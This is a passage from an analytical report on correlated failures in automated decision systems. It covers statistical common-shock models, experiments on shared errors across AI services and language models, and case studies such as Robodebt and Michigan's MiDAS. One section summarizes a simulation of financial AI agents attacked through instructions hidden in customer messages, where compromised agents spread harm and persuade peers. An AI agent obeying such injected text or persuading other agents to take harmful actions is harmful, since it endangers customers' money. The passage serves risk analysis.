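The table compares the models for a million claims a year. All of them have p = 0.1%, and all except the binomial have ρ = 0.001. The standard deviation is 32 errors in the binomial model and 1,000 in every other row. In the first common-shock row, a defect occurs once a century and hits 1.0% of claims. In the second, a defect occurs once in a thousand years and hits 3.2%.

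| Model | Median year | Worst year (1 in 200) | 1-in-10,000 year | Average of the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,120 | 1,090 |
| Beta-binomial | 690 | 5,300 | 9,200 | 5,600 |
| Normal-threshold | 700 | 5,900 | 13,300 | 6,500 |
| Common shock, q = 1% | 900 | 10,900 | 11,200 | 10,900 |
| Common shock, q = 0.1% | 970 | 1,050 | 32,800 | 4,200 |

When q is 1%, half of the shock years are worse than the 1-in-200 level, so the 1-in-200 year is a typical shock year. When q is 0.1%, shock years are too rare to affect that level. The 1-in-200 year is then an unlucky ordinary year with about 1,050 errors, fewer than in the binomial model, while a typical shock year brings about 32,600. An agency that prepared for 1,050 errors would meet the 1-in-200 standard but would face about 30 times that many when the defect came.

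The mean and the correlation don't determine the chance of an extreme year, because the mean depends only on single claims and ρ only on pairs. In all four correlated models, the chance that two randomly chosen claims are both wrong is about two in a million. The chance that three are all wrong is 6 in a billion in the beta-binomial model, 14 in a billion for the once-a-century defect, and 36 in a billion for the once-a-millennium one. The models differ even more for larger groups of claims, and the chance of a year with 30,000 errors depends on very large groups. In the common-shock model, ρ depends on roughly qs², so making the defect ten times rarer and about three times larger leaves ρ unchanged.

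The mean and standard deviation limit how many errors a 1-in-200 year can have. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, that number can be at most √199, or about 14.1, standard deviations above the mean. For the agency, the limit is about 15,100 errors, and a common shock can come close to it. With p and ρ fixed, the 1-in-200 year has about 4,100 errors when q is 10%, 8,100 when q is 2%, and nearly 15,000 when q is just above 0.5%. The number drops to about 1,050 when q is just below 0.5%.

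That drop comes from the definition of the worst year, since the agency's situation hardly changes when q moves from 0.51% to 0.49%. The expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years declines without such a jump, from 10,900 errors at a q of 1% to about 8,100 at 0.5% and 4,200 at 0.1%. It is therefore the safer measure for systems whose main danger is a rare defect. But an average of 4,200 is still a poor description of a year with 32,600 errors, so it helps to record the shock separately, as a yearly probability and a size.

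### Why adding cases doesn't remove a shared shock

A simulation of AI agents shows how much a shared cause can add to the reserves that a group of systems needs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve economists, models agents that handle customer accounts and can move money. The simulation covers 500,000 sessions, each with 12 steps at which an agent could take a harmful action. An attack on the agents, for example through instructions hidden in a customer's message, occurs in 3% of sessions.

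A latent factor shared by the whole fleet determines when attacks coincide. As in the normal-threshold model, each session has a hidden score and is attacked when that score is among the lowest 3%. Nagaraj and Lee set the latent correlation to 0.55, which gives a correlation of about 0.21 between the attack indicators of two sessions. During an attack, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rises from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share of the damage falls from 85% to 25%, and the reach of each action grows 2.5-fold.

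Leaving aside irreversible losses, a single agent requires $2,245 in capital at the 99% level. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the requirement falls to $153 per agent, much closer to the expected loss of $59. If all 256 share a base model, the requirement is $782 per agent, which raises the total for the fleet from about $39,000 to about $200,000.

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, pooling agents that share one base model still cuts the requirement per agent by about 65%, compared with 93% under independence. This contradicts their claim that such a fleet earns "zero diversification credit". Pooling would cut nothing only if the agents' losses always rose and fell together, and a latent correlation of 0.55 is well short of that. More importantly, they chose the correlation rather than measuring it. They state that none of their numbers is calibrated to a real deployment, and that readers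 should treat the figures as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts". The fivefold gap between $153 and $782 follows from the chosen inputs, so it isn't evidence of how correlated real agents are.

Their theorem on diversification does not depend on these inputs. Suppose each agent's harm is the sum of an individual part, with mean μ, and a common part, which equals M with probability q and zero otherwise. As the number of agents grows, the individual parts average out to μ by the law of large numbers. The common part is the same for everyone, so averaging leaves it unchanged. If q is no larger than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall of the average harm over the worst 1 − τ of cases approaches

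Mq/(1 − τ) + μ,

while the expected harm is only Mq + μ. The gap between the two, Mqτ/(1 − τ), does not contain the number of agents. In a numerical check with M = 1, μ = 0.15, q = 3% and τ = 95%, the formula gives 0.75, against an expected harm of 0.18. A simulated fleet of 2,048 agents came to 0.752.

In the benefit agency example, claims take the place of agents, μ = 0.09%, M and q are both 1%, and τ = 99%. The expected shortfall is then 1.09% of claims, which is 10,900 for a million claims, as in the table, and 1,090,000 for a hundred million. The standard deviation has the same kind of floor, as shown in the previous section, and the theorem extends it to expected shortfall, the average of the worst years. The result does not hold for the 1-in-200 quantile, which stays near the baseline whenever q is below 0.5%.

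The theorem assumes that the shock reaches the whole fleet and proves that adding members can't dilute it. It doesn't establish how often such shocks happen or how much damage they do, and an agency would need to know both. Pooling can still help against other losses. *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) considers an insurance pool in which a common shock hits every member in proportion to the member's exposure. It shows that sharing losses can still lower the risk of ruin, because the pool absorbs members' individual bad luck even though it can't absorb the shock.

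Separate causes, however, do spread the risk. Suppose the agency divides its claims equally among ten independently built systems, each with a 1% yearly chance of a defect that spoils 1% of its own claims. The expected total is still 1,000 errors, but each defect now adds 1,000 errors instead of 10,000, and the worst year falls from 10,900 to about 2,000. The tradeoff is that the agency will face a defect in about one year in ten. The benefit depends on the ten systems having unrelated defects.

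### Common cause and contagion

Errors can also occur together through contagion, where one error causes another. Suppose the system wrongly records a claimant's income and then uses that record to decide her partner's claim. Correcting the record in time would have prevented the second error. A faulty update is instead a common cause, because it directly makes each decision wrong, and correcting one decision leaves the others wrong.

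How far contagion spreads depends on the branching ratio R, the average number of further errors that each error triggers. If R is below 1, one original error leads on average to 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R), errors in total. If R is 0.5, 500 of the agency's 1,000 errors would be original and the other 500 would follow from them. If the number of errors that each error triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the variance is 1/(1 − R)² times the variance without contagion. The standard deviation is then 63 errors when R is 0.5 and 316 when R is 0.9.

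This factor doesn't grow with the number of claims, so the relative spread still shrinks as volume rises. With R at 0.9, a standard deviation of 32% of the mean at a million claims falls to 3.2% at a hundred million. Contagion below the threshold therefore behaves like correlation within many small groups, which a large agency can average out, unlike a common shock.

Above the threshold, contagion can reach a large part of the system. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents connected at random, where each compromised agent can compromise those connected to it. When R exceeds 1, an outbreak may die out early, but if it doesn't it reaches a fraction S of the fleet, where S solves

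S = 1 − e^(−RS).

The solution is about 31% when R is 1.2, 64% when it is 1.6 and 80% when it is 2. Such an outbreak would look much like a common shock if we saw only the totals.

Spreading failures and shared flaws call for different remedies. If R is 2 and the operator divides the fleet into 16 isolated segments, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most about 5% of the fleet instead of 80%. But if all 16 segments run the same model, a flaw in that model still affects every one of them. Isolation can also be incomplete, because agents that can't reach each other's systems may still read each other's messages, and a compromised agent can persuade others to act. Nagaraj and Lee add the R from persuasion to the R from technical spread. A technical network with an R of 0.8 is safe by itself, but if persuasion contributes another 0.4, the total of 1.2 is above the threshold of 1.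 The sum is correct only if a persuaded agent spreads the problem by both routes, which they assume.

Agents that respond to each other can also magnify a common shock. In another of their models, each agent's harm includes a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers, which multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ). At a λ of 0.5, the harm from a common shock doubles. Without a shock and with a constant λ, the average harm is higher but a large fleet has no heavy tail. A tail appears if λ rises under stress, because the stress then affects all agents at once, even if each runs on a different model.

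Nagaraj and Lee call this rise in λ a conjecture. The experiments they cite, by Hansen and Lee in 2025, give only partial evidence on it. Language models in a financial herding experiment followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for human professionals, which suggests a low λ. The models followed the crowd more when told to maximise profit, so λ depends on how an operator sets them up. Nobody has tested whether λ rises under stress.

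Nagaraj and Lee point out that a hidden common factor, contagion and mutual response can all leave the same pattern in aggregate data, so yearly totals cannot distinguish them. They suggest varying which agents can contact one another and observing whether failures still coincide. A simpler check for a benefit system is to rerun a wrong decision with correct records from all the other cases. If the decision is still wrong, contagion through those records can't be the whole explanation.

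## Experiments: how often AI systems fail on the same cases

Dividing the agency's claims among separately built systems helps only to the extent that their defects are unrelated. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested this by giving the same cases to several systems and counting how often they fail together. These counts compare different systems on the same case, so they don't measure ρ, which describes one system's cases over a year. But a few of the experiments also show how much a change in software or instructions shifts a single system's error rate.

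### Programs written by different people

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the versions vote on each answer. As with the emergency pumps, the expected gain depends on failures being independent.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million further cases. Six versions never failed, and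 the average failure rate across all 27 was about 0.07%.

To test independence, they used each version's failure rate to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same case if the failures were unrelated. The expected number was about 126 cases in a million. They observed 1,255, roughly 100 standard deviations more, and on two cases eight versions failed at once. Yet the correlation was small, about 0.02 when pooled over all pairs of versions. Because failures were so rare, this small correlation made pairs of versions fail together about 35 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

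Some of the versions that failed together contained different faults, which happened to show up on the same unusual inputs. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a theory of this in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input. Two versions written separately then both fail on a random input with probability

p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ over all inputs. This is the formula for the mixture model, with inputs in place of years. Programmers who never speak to each other will still produce correlated failures if some inputs are harder than others. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller added in 1989 that the correlation can be negative if two teams work so differently that the inputs one finds hard are easy for the other.

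Supporters of N-version programming, notably Algirdas Avižienis at UCLA, objected that students working under a loose development process were bound to share mistakes. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested the assumption of independence and had never claimed the method was useless. A stricter process may well make errors less correlated, but Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives reason to expect some correlation under any process, unless the teams find different inputs hard.

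### Commercial AI services

Toups and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on AI services that companies were selling. Their data cover eleven sets of faces, voice recordings and texts, with three competing services for each task. As a baseline they use the Poisson-binomial distribution, which extends the binomial to trials with unequal probabilities. Under this baseline, the chance that all three services fail on an item is simply the product of their error rates. The table compares that product with the share of items that all three services got wrong:

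| Dataset | Error rates | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment) | 14%, 22%, 48% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| WAIMAI (sentiment) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
| SHOP (sentiment) | 8%, 10%, 12% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 43 |
| FLUENT (speech) | 2%, 3%, 8% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 |

If the three services' errors were independent, all three would be expected to fail on about one of the 30,000 spoken commands in the FLUENT dataset. They all failed on about 300. The best service got 1.9% of the recordings wrong, and both competitors also failed on about half of those. A customer who switched services after an error would have gained much less than the error rates suggest.

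As errors become rarer, the expected number of joint failures shrinks very quickly, so the ratios grow even if the correlation doesn't. These figures don't give the exact correlation between the two best services, but the share of items that all three got wrong sets a lower limit. The correlation was at least 0.40 on DIGIT, where those two services had error rates above 20%, and at least 0.45 on FLUENT, where the rates were around 2%, so a low error rate does not by itself protect against shared failures.

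To test whether these items are simply harder, Toups and colleagues tried a model in which a fraction of the items is hard for every service and the services fail independently given an item's difficulty. The model fit the data only if about a quarter of the items were about 3.5 times as error-prone as the average, which they consider extreme. They also looked at photographs of faces that ten people had labelled. Joint failures were more common where the labellers disagreed, but they also occurred where all or nearly all the labellers gave the same answer, so difficulty for people accounts for only part of the overlap. The services may have had similar training data or designs, but their makers disclosed too little for anyone to check.

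Improvements to the services did little to reduce the overlap. When one service improved from one year to the next, only 10% of its gains were on items that both competitors had got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. If this pattern continues, a growing proportion of the remaining errors will be shared as individual systems improve.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

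Kim and colleagues carried out the largest comparison of language models, using results from two public leaderboards. On one, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions; on the other, 71 models answered 14,042. They measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

The average of about 60% mentioned earlier comes from the smaller leaderboard, where every question has four options. On the larger one, where most questions have ten, the average was 42%, compared with a chance level of 12.7%. Every pair of models on the larger leaderboard exceeded the chance level, as did 97.5% of pairs on the smaller one.

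Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most when both are wrong. On the larger leaderboard, being from the same company added about 7 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more. On the smaller leaderboard, a typical pair from different companies agreed on about 60% of the cases both got wrong. The regression predicts about 74% for such a pair if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

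Buying from different suppliers does not guarantee different models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the two. An agency that bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

Agreement when wrong measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, so it is a poor measure of whether their failures are correlated. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, independently, and each question has one wrong answer that both models give whenever they fail. They are both wrong on only 1% of questions, as independence predicts, yet their agreement when wrong is 100%. This agreement matters when three or more systems vote, because matching wrong answers can outvote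 the right one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes both aspects into account. They start from error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people:

k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of cases on which both systems are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if they fail independently. For two independent models that are each 90% accurate, c_exp is 82%. If c_obs is 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. Without those probabilities, a model that is 51% sure of the first option and one that is 51% sure of the second would count as disagreeing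 completely.

With this measure, Goel and colleagues also find that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. One possible explanation is that capable models learned from much the same data and picked up the same misconceptions. Another is that the test itself may produce the pattern. As models improve, they stop failing on the easy questions, and the questions they still fail include some with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, all the good models are marked wrong for giving the same right answer. Both research teams calculate chance agreement as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options, so neither chance level accounts for tempting ones.

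Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models make the same errors only because some wrong answers are tempting. They had 38 models answer every question in ten test sets five times. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models in general are to pick each question's wrong answers. They then measured how far the pair's matching errors exceeded the level this estimate predicts. The excess averaged roughly 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so tempting answers don't explain all of the overlap.

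Their chance level still assumes that the two models in a pair fail on unrelated questions. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and their wrong answers to a given question match half the time. If both fail on exactly the same questions because those are the hard ones, the excess is 0.47, even though the models have nothing special in common. Tieman and Markou point out that their outcome combines failing together with choosing the same answer, and that separating the two would clarify what their measure captures.

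They mainly wanted to know whether one can predict which models will fail together without testing them on the task. They collected about 190,000 answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much two models' answers have in common by compressing them jointly with a standard algorithm. The more patterns two texts share, the smaller the joint file. They then removed the part of the result that depends only on which characters the texts contain, leaving the part that depends on the characters' order. Pairs that differed more on this measure had fewer matching errors on all ten test sets. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The excess agreement was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different.

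A rank correlation of this size accounts for only about 5% of the variation between pairs, so the measure is a weak guide for choosing two models. It does better than comparing what the answers mean, where excess agreement was 0.141 for pairs with similar meanings and 0.139 for pairs with dissimilar meanings. Even the most different pairs agreed more often than chance would predict, so an agency could use the measure to rule out near-copies but not to find systems that fail independently.

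### Shared data and shared base models

The reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler have a commercial interest in whether AI systems fail together, because an insurer that covers many such systems loses heavily if they do. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, their researchers Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained models that shared either the data, most of the input variables, or the base model, and measured how strongly their errors were correlated.

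Models of a similar type made similar errors when they shared data. On a set of Californian house prices, the errors of three common methods (random forests, boosted trees and additive models) correlated above 0.7. On a set of images, the errors of different types of model were often only weakly correlated. Errors were more widely correlated among language models fine-tuned to classify financial news, which Li and colleagues attribute to the transformer design that all these models share.

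One experiment tested the effect of shared variables by training eight versions of a house-price model, each with a different variable left out. The versions' errors were moderately to strongly correlated, and most strongly among those that kept the most informative variables, location and income. Two benefit systems that both rely mainly on the same income register would probably also make correlated errors, even if their other inputs differ.

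Li and colleagues' test of shared base models is closer to the agency's problem. They adapted each of several base models to several tasks and compared the error rates. Image models built on the VGG family of base models had lower error rates on every task than those built on the ResNet family. Among the text tasks, the error rates of three that concerned financial sentiment or emotion rose and fell together as the base model changed, but the error rate for sorting news by topic did not follow the same pattern. If an agency uses one base model for its housing, disability and childcare claims, replacing the model could therefore raise the error rates of all three at once. In the grouped model of the earlier section, this is a correlation between groups, which a large agency can't average out.

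The size of the effect is harder to judge. The correlation shows whether the error rates rise and fall together, but not how much they vary, and the variance of the yearly total depends on both. Each correlation is also based on only a few base models. Li and colleagues trained on small samples and did not try to reach high accuracy, so their models failed far more often than a working system would. For the classification tasks, they used a measure of association called φ_K, which can't replace an ordinary correlation in the variance formula.

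### Résumé screening

Researchers have studied hiring most from this angle. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against each of 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of these 1,800 pairs by hand and defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a rater scores a résumé too low, every model appears to score it too high. If the models' own errors were independent of each other and the human ratings were as noisy as the models', the measured correlation would still be 0.5.

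They then simulated a job market in which each firm ranks the same applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter and leave out the other 75%. With 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the figure is not an error rate, but it does show that using different models leaves out far fewer applicants than using one, even though the models' rankings are still far from independent.

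A further simulation limited each firm to a single hire, with 30 firms and 60 applicants. Thirty people go without a job however the firms choose, so correlation affects who is rejected but not how many. When all firms used the same model, they were less likely to hire the applicants whom people had rated highest. Applicants who got offers got more of them and ended up at firms they preferred. Applying widely also helped less. Submitting 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled the chance of a job when firms shared a single model, but raised it sevenfold when firms chose at random. The benefit agency has no fixed number of places, so each wrong refusal there adds to the total harm.

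*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict these findings. The study used generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate had one to three more of the qualifications listed in a job advertisement, so the right choice was known. Nine models compared the candidates and could abstain if they found no difference. With that option, the models' errors agreed less than one third of the time, the rate that Castleman and colleagues take as chance. When the models had to choose, agreement among the three best rose above 0.75.

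This result is weaker evidence for independence than it seems, because the paper doesn't define the measure clearly. The figure may be the share of cases that both models got wrong among those that at least one got wrong. For two independent models with error rates of 10%, that share is about 5%, so a result somewhat below one third could still reflect a strong correlation. The figure cannot be how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, because that rate would be much higher. If models must choose between two candidates, two wrong models always agree. If they can also abstain, there are two ways to be wrong, but 93% of the median model's errors were abstentions, and two such models would agree on about 87% of their joint errors even if they were independent.

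Other figures in the paper do suggest shared failures. For the great majority of résumé pairs, at least half of the models were wrong together in 9% of the errors. Independent models with the same average error rate of 17% would produce about 3%. The option to abstain still matters because it changes the kind of harm. When several models abstain on the same application, a person has to look at it, whereas a shared wrong choice may go unnoticed.

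### Human deciders

High correlations between AI systems would be less of a concern if the people they replace also failed on the same cases. Toups and colleagues compared AI systems and people directly on 656 photographs of skin lesions that had been diagnosed by biopsy. Two AI models and two board-certified dermatologists judged whether each lesion was malignant. Both pairs failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the excess was larger for the dermatologists.

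The overlap had a different pattern. The two models failed together on 8.2% more of the images of the darkest skin than expected if their errors were independent, and on 1.5% fewer of the images of the lightest. The dermatologists' excess of shared failures did not vary significantly with skin tone. The models failed together almost exactly as often as expected under independence on images that both dermatologists got right, but more often than expected on images that both got wrong. This suggests that some of the same images are hard for both people and models. But two doctors are a very small sample, and they may have had similar training.

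Other comparisons give mixed results. Human programmers' mistakes coincided far more often than chance would predict in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers with different designs made very similar errors, while the overlap between classifiers and people was barely above chance. That result favours human review of automated decisions, although it concerns image recognition and older models.

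For the yearly total, the relevant comparison is between one system and a whole workforce. If 1,000 caseworkers decide 1,000 claims each, one person's misunderstanding of a rule affects at most 1,000 claims. An error can affect all million claims only if its cause reaches every caseworker, as a wrong instruction in the manual would. We can't learn about either situation from the dermatologists, because they judged the same images only once.

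### One system under changing conditions

A leaderboard gives each model a single error rate, however many questions it contains, and spread cannot be estimated from a single value. The studies so far are therefore compatible with almost any value of ρ. Some evidence comes closer to measuring ρ because it covers many cases handled by one system.

Clustered standard errors are the most common example. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide to testing language models, reports that allowing for related questions can more than triple the standard error of a test score. Tripling the standard error multiplies the variance by nine. With 17 questions about each text, this implies a correlation of 0.5 between questions about the same text. If the agency's claims came in groups of 17 with the same correlation, ρ averaged over all pairs of claims would be only 0.000008, but the standard deviation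 would rise from 32 to 95 errors and the worst year from about 1,080 to about 1,250.

Near-identical claims could have a larger effect, for example when one employer's redundancies lead to hundreds of similar applications. Random variation in a model's answers may do little to break up such groups. In an experiment cited by Kim and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked a model for the same program many times, and the results varied less than the programs in its training data. Changing the prompt or the setting that controls randomness did not solve the problem. If claims in sets of 20 had a correlation of 0.9, the agency's standard deviation would be about 135 errors, which is still modest.

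A change to the system itself can affect all the claims. The update to Amazon's sentiment service mentioned earlier reduced errors by a net 303 texts, or 2.5 percentage points. It fixed 78 of the texts that both competitors had got wrong, and these were 11.6% of all its fixes, so it must have fixed about 670 texts and introduced errors in about 370 others. Even an update that lowers the error rate can cause wrong decisions for people who would previously have received correct ones.

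Changing a model's instructions can matter more. Castleman and colleagues repeated their résumé comparisons with two reworded prompts with the same meaning. GPT-5 had an error rate of 6% with all three wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates of 6%, 7% and 10%, and Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, had rates of 4%, 13% and 31%. All of Gemma's errors with the 31% wording were abstentions, so a firm using that prompt would have faced a sudden backlog rather than many wrong choices.

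If each version or wording is equally likely to be in use in a given year, ρ can be calculated from these rates with the formula for mixtures, Var(Q)/[p(1 − p)]. Because the agency's errors are much rarer, the table then converts each ρ to an error rate of 0.1%, holding the latent correlation of the normal-threshold model fixed. The value for Amazon's service is based on an assumed average error rate of 15%, in the middle of the range for the three services.

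| Change | ρ at the measured error rate | ρ at an error rate of 0.1% | Standard deviation for a million claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, three wordings | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Amazon's service, one update | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three wordings | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 400 |
| Gemma 3 12B, three wordings | 0.09 | 0.006 | 2,400 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median of the nine models on this measure, has a ρ of roughly 0.0002. That is much smaller than the correlations of 0.4 and more between different systems, but it still multiplies the agency's standard deviation by about 13.

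The values are rough, and the conversion is the weakest step, because rare errors may not respond to a change of wording as common ones do. Some of the smaller differences are probably sampling noise. An agency also wouldn't pick its wording at random each year. It would test a new wording and might keep the old one for a decade, which would lower ρ. But none of these experiments includes a broken data feed or a faulty release that testing misses, and a single such event could outweigh everything in the table.

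An agency could get a better estimate by running a fixed set of old claims with known answers through every new version. With ρ at 0.0001, a typical bad version raises the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.13%. To detect that difference, the set would need about 100,000 claims if the two versions' errors were unrelated, and fewer if the new version mostly repeated the old one's mistakes.

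## Case reports: automated decisions that went wrong together

Most evidence about defects that pass testing comes from audits, court cases and recall notices, not experiments. Four cases are documented well enough to describe with the common-shock model, in which a defect arises with yearly probability q and makes a share s of the year's decisions wrong. They concern unemployment fraud in Michigan, welfare debts in Australia, public health insurance in the United States, and Waymo's driverless cars. Only the cars rely on machine learning. The government systems applied fixed rules, so they are evidence about automation in general more than about AI.

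### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If it received no satisfactory answer, it could issue a finding of fraud without staff review. It applied this rule to everyone, although a mismatch can have an innocent explanation and an unanswered letter may only mean that the claimant has moved. Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

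The error rate depends on which findings are counted. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to *State review: 93% of state unemployment fraud findings were wrong* (Michigan Public, 2016). The 93% in that title comes from a review of only some of those cases. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) gives the number of people wrongly accused. Combined with the 93% rate, that number implies that the review covered roughly 21,500 cases.

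In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed about 28,000 cases from the same period. By May it had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year, a much smaller share than in the earlier review, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The earlier review had probably concentrated on cases that the computer decided alone. If the two reviews didn't overlap and the 47.5% rate held for the rest of the 2017 cases, about 33,000 of 49,500 findings, or two thirds, were wrong.

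A third figure comes from appeals. In 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, Open Minds reports. The results of appeals would have overstated the error rate among all findings, because people who know they are innocent have the most reason to appeal. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time. Counting successful appeals would therefore have understated the number of errors.

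In the autumn of 2015, the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. This puts the detection time, from the start of the defect until somebody found and stopped it, at about 22 months. Journalists had been reporting on the false accusations for about a year when the auditor's findings came out in April 2016. Correction took two years beyond the detection time. In August 2017, the agency announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. That sum excludes staff time for two reviews and whatever the accused lost while they waited.

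Nobody knows what share of fraud findings would have been wrong in an ordinary year. Even if it had been as high as 10%, independent errors in 49,500 findings would have produced about 4,950 wrong accusations, with only a 1-in-200 chance of more than about 5,100.

Policy was partly at fault, because managers chose to issue the software's accusations without a human check. The accusations themselves were system errors, because neither lawmakers nor the agency intended to fine people who had reported their income honestly.

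### Australia's income averaging

The Robodebt software worked as its owners intended. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, as APRA, Australia's financial regulator, explains in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The tax office has only her total for the year, which the scheme averages over 26 fortnights to get A$1,000 a fortnight. Because she reported none of this while on benefits, the scheme treats it as half a year of concealed income and bills her for the benefits.

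Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year but fails for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry into the scheme, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission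 into the Robodebt Scheme*, so the number of people harmed is uncertain by at least 15%. The scheme must have checked the incomes of more than 433,000 people, since that figure counts only those who received debts.

Under the law, every debt that rested only on averaged income was an error, because averaging could not prove a debt. Some of the people billed may have owed money, but no one can tell how many from the averages. The software may still have made hardly any errors by its specification, and it would have passed a test that compared its output with the department's instructions.

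The distinction matters for deciding what to blame on automation. A thousand caseworkers following the same instruction by hand would have made the same correlated errors, only more slowly. Extra software testing or a second, separately built program would not have prevented the errors, because the software would still have implemented the same policy.

The scheme continued long after people had noticed its defect. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, about 18 months after the scheme started, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government continued for almost three more years and stopped raising debts solely on averages in November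 2019, around the time that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. The detection time was therefore about 52 months, and the defect was public knowledge for most of that time.

The New Daily (2023) reports that in 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion and decided to reduce to zero all debts raised wholly or partly through averaging. The inquiry had a budget of about A$30 million. Comparing the scheme with independent errors makes little sense, because its method was unlawful from the first day and there was no ordinary error rate for it to depart from.

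### Medicaid renewals by household

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and a related programme, CHIP, covers children. States run both programmes under federal rules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, states that accepted extra federal money could not remove people from Medicaid. Removals resumed in April 2023, and states had to check the eligibility of everyone enrolled.

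Federal rules require states to try to renew each person's Medicaid automatically, using data they already hold, before sending a form. Many states' systems instead tested whole households. For example, a mother and two children might have an income slightly above the limit for adults but well below the limit for children, which is usually higher. A correct system would renew the children and send a form only for the mother. The faulty systems sent forms for all three, and if no form came back, all three lost their insurance. *Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding*, published by the health policy organisation KFF, describes this error and reports the states' estimate that it harmed roughly 500,000 people.

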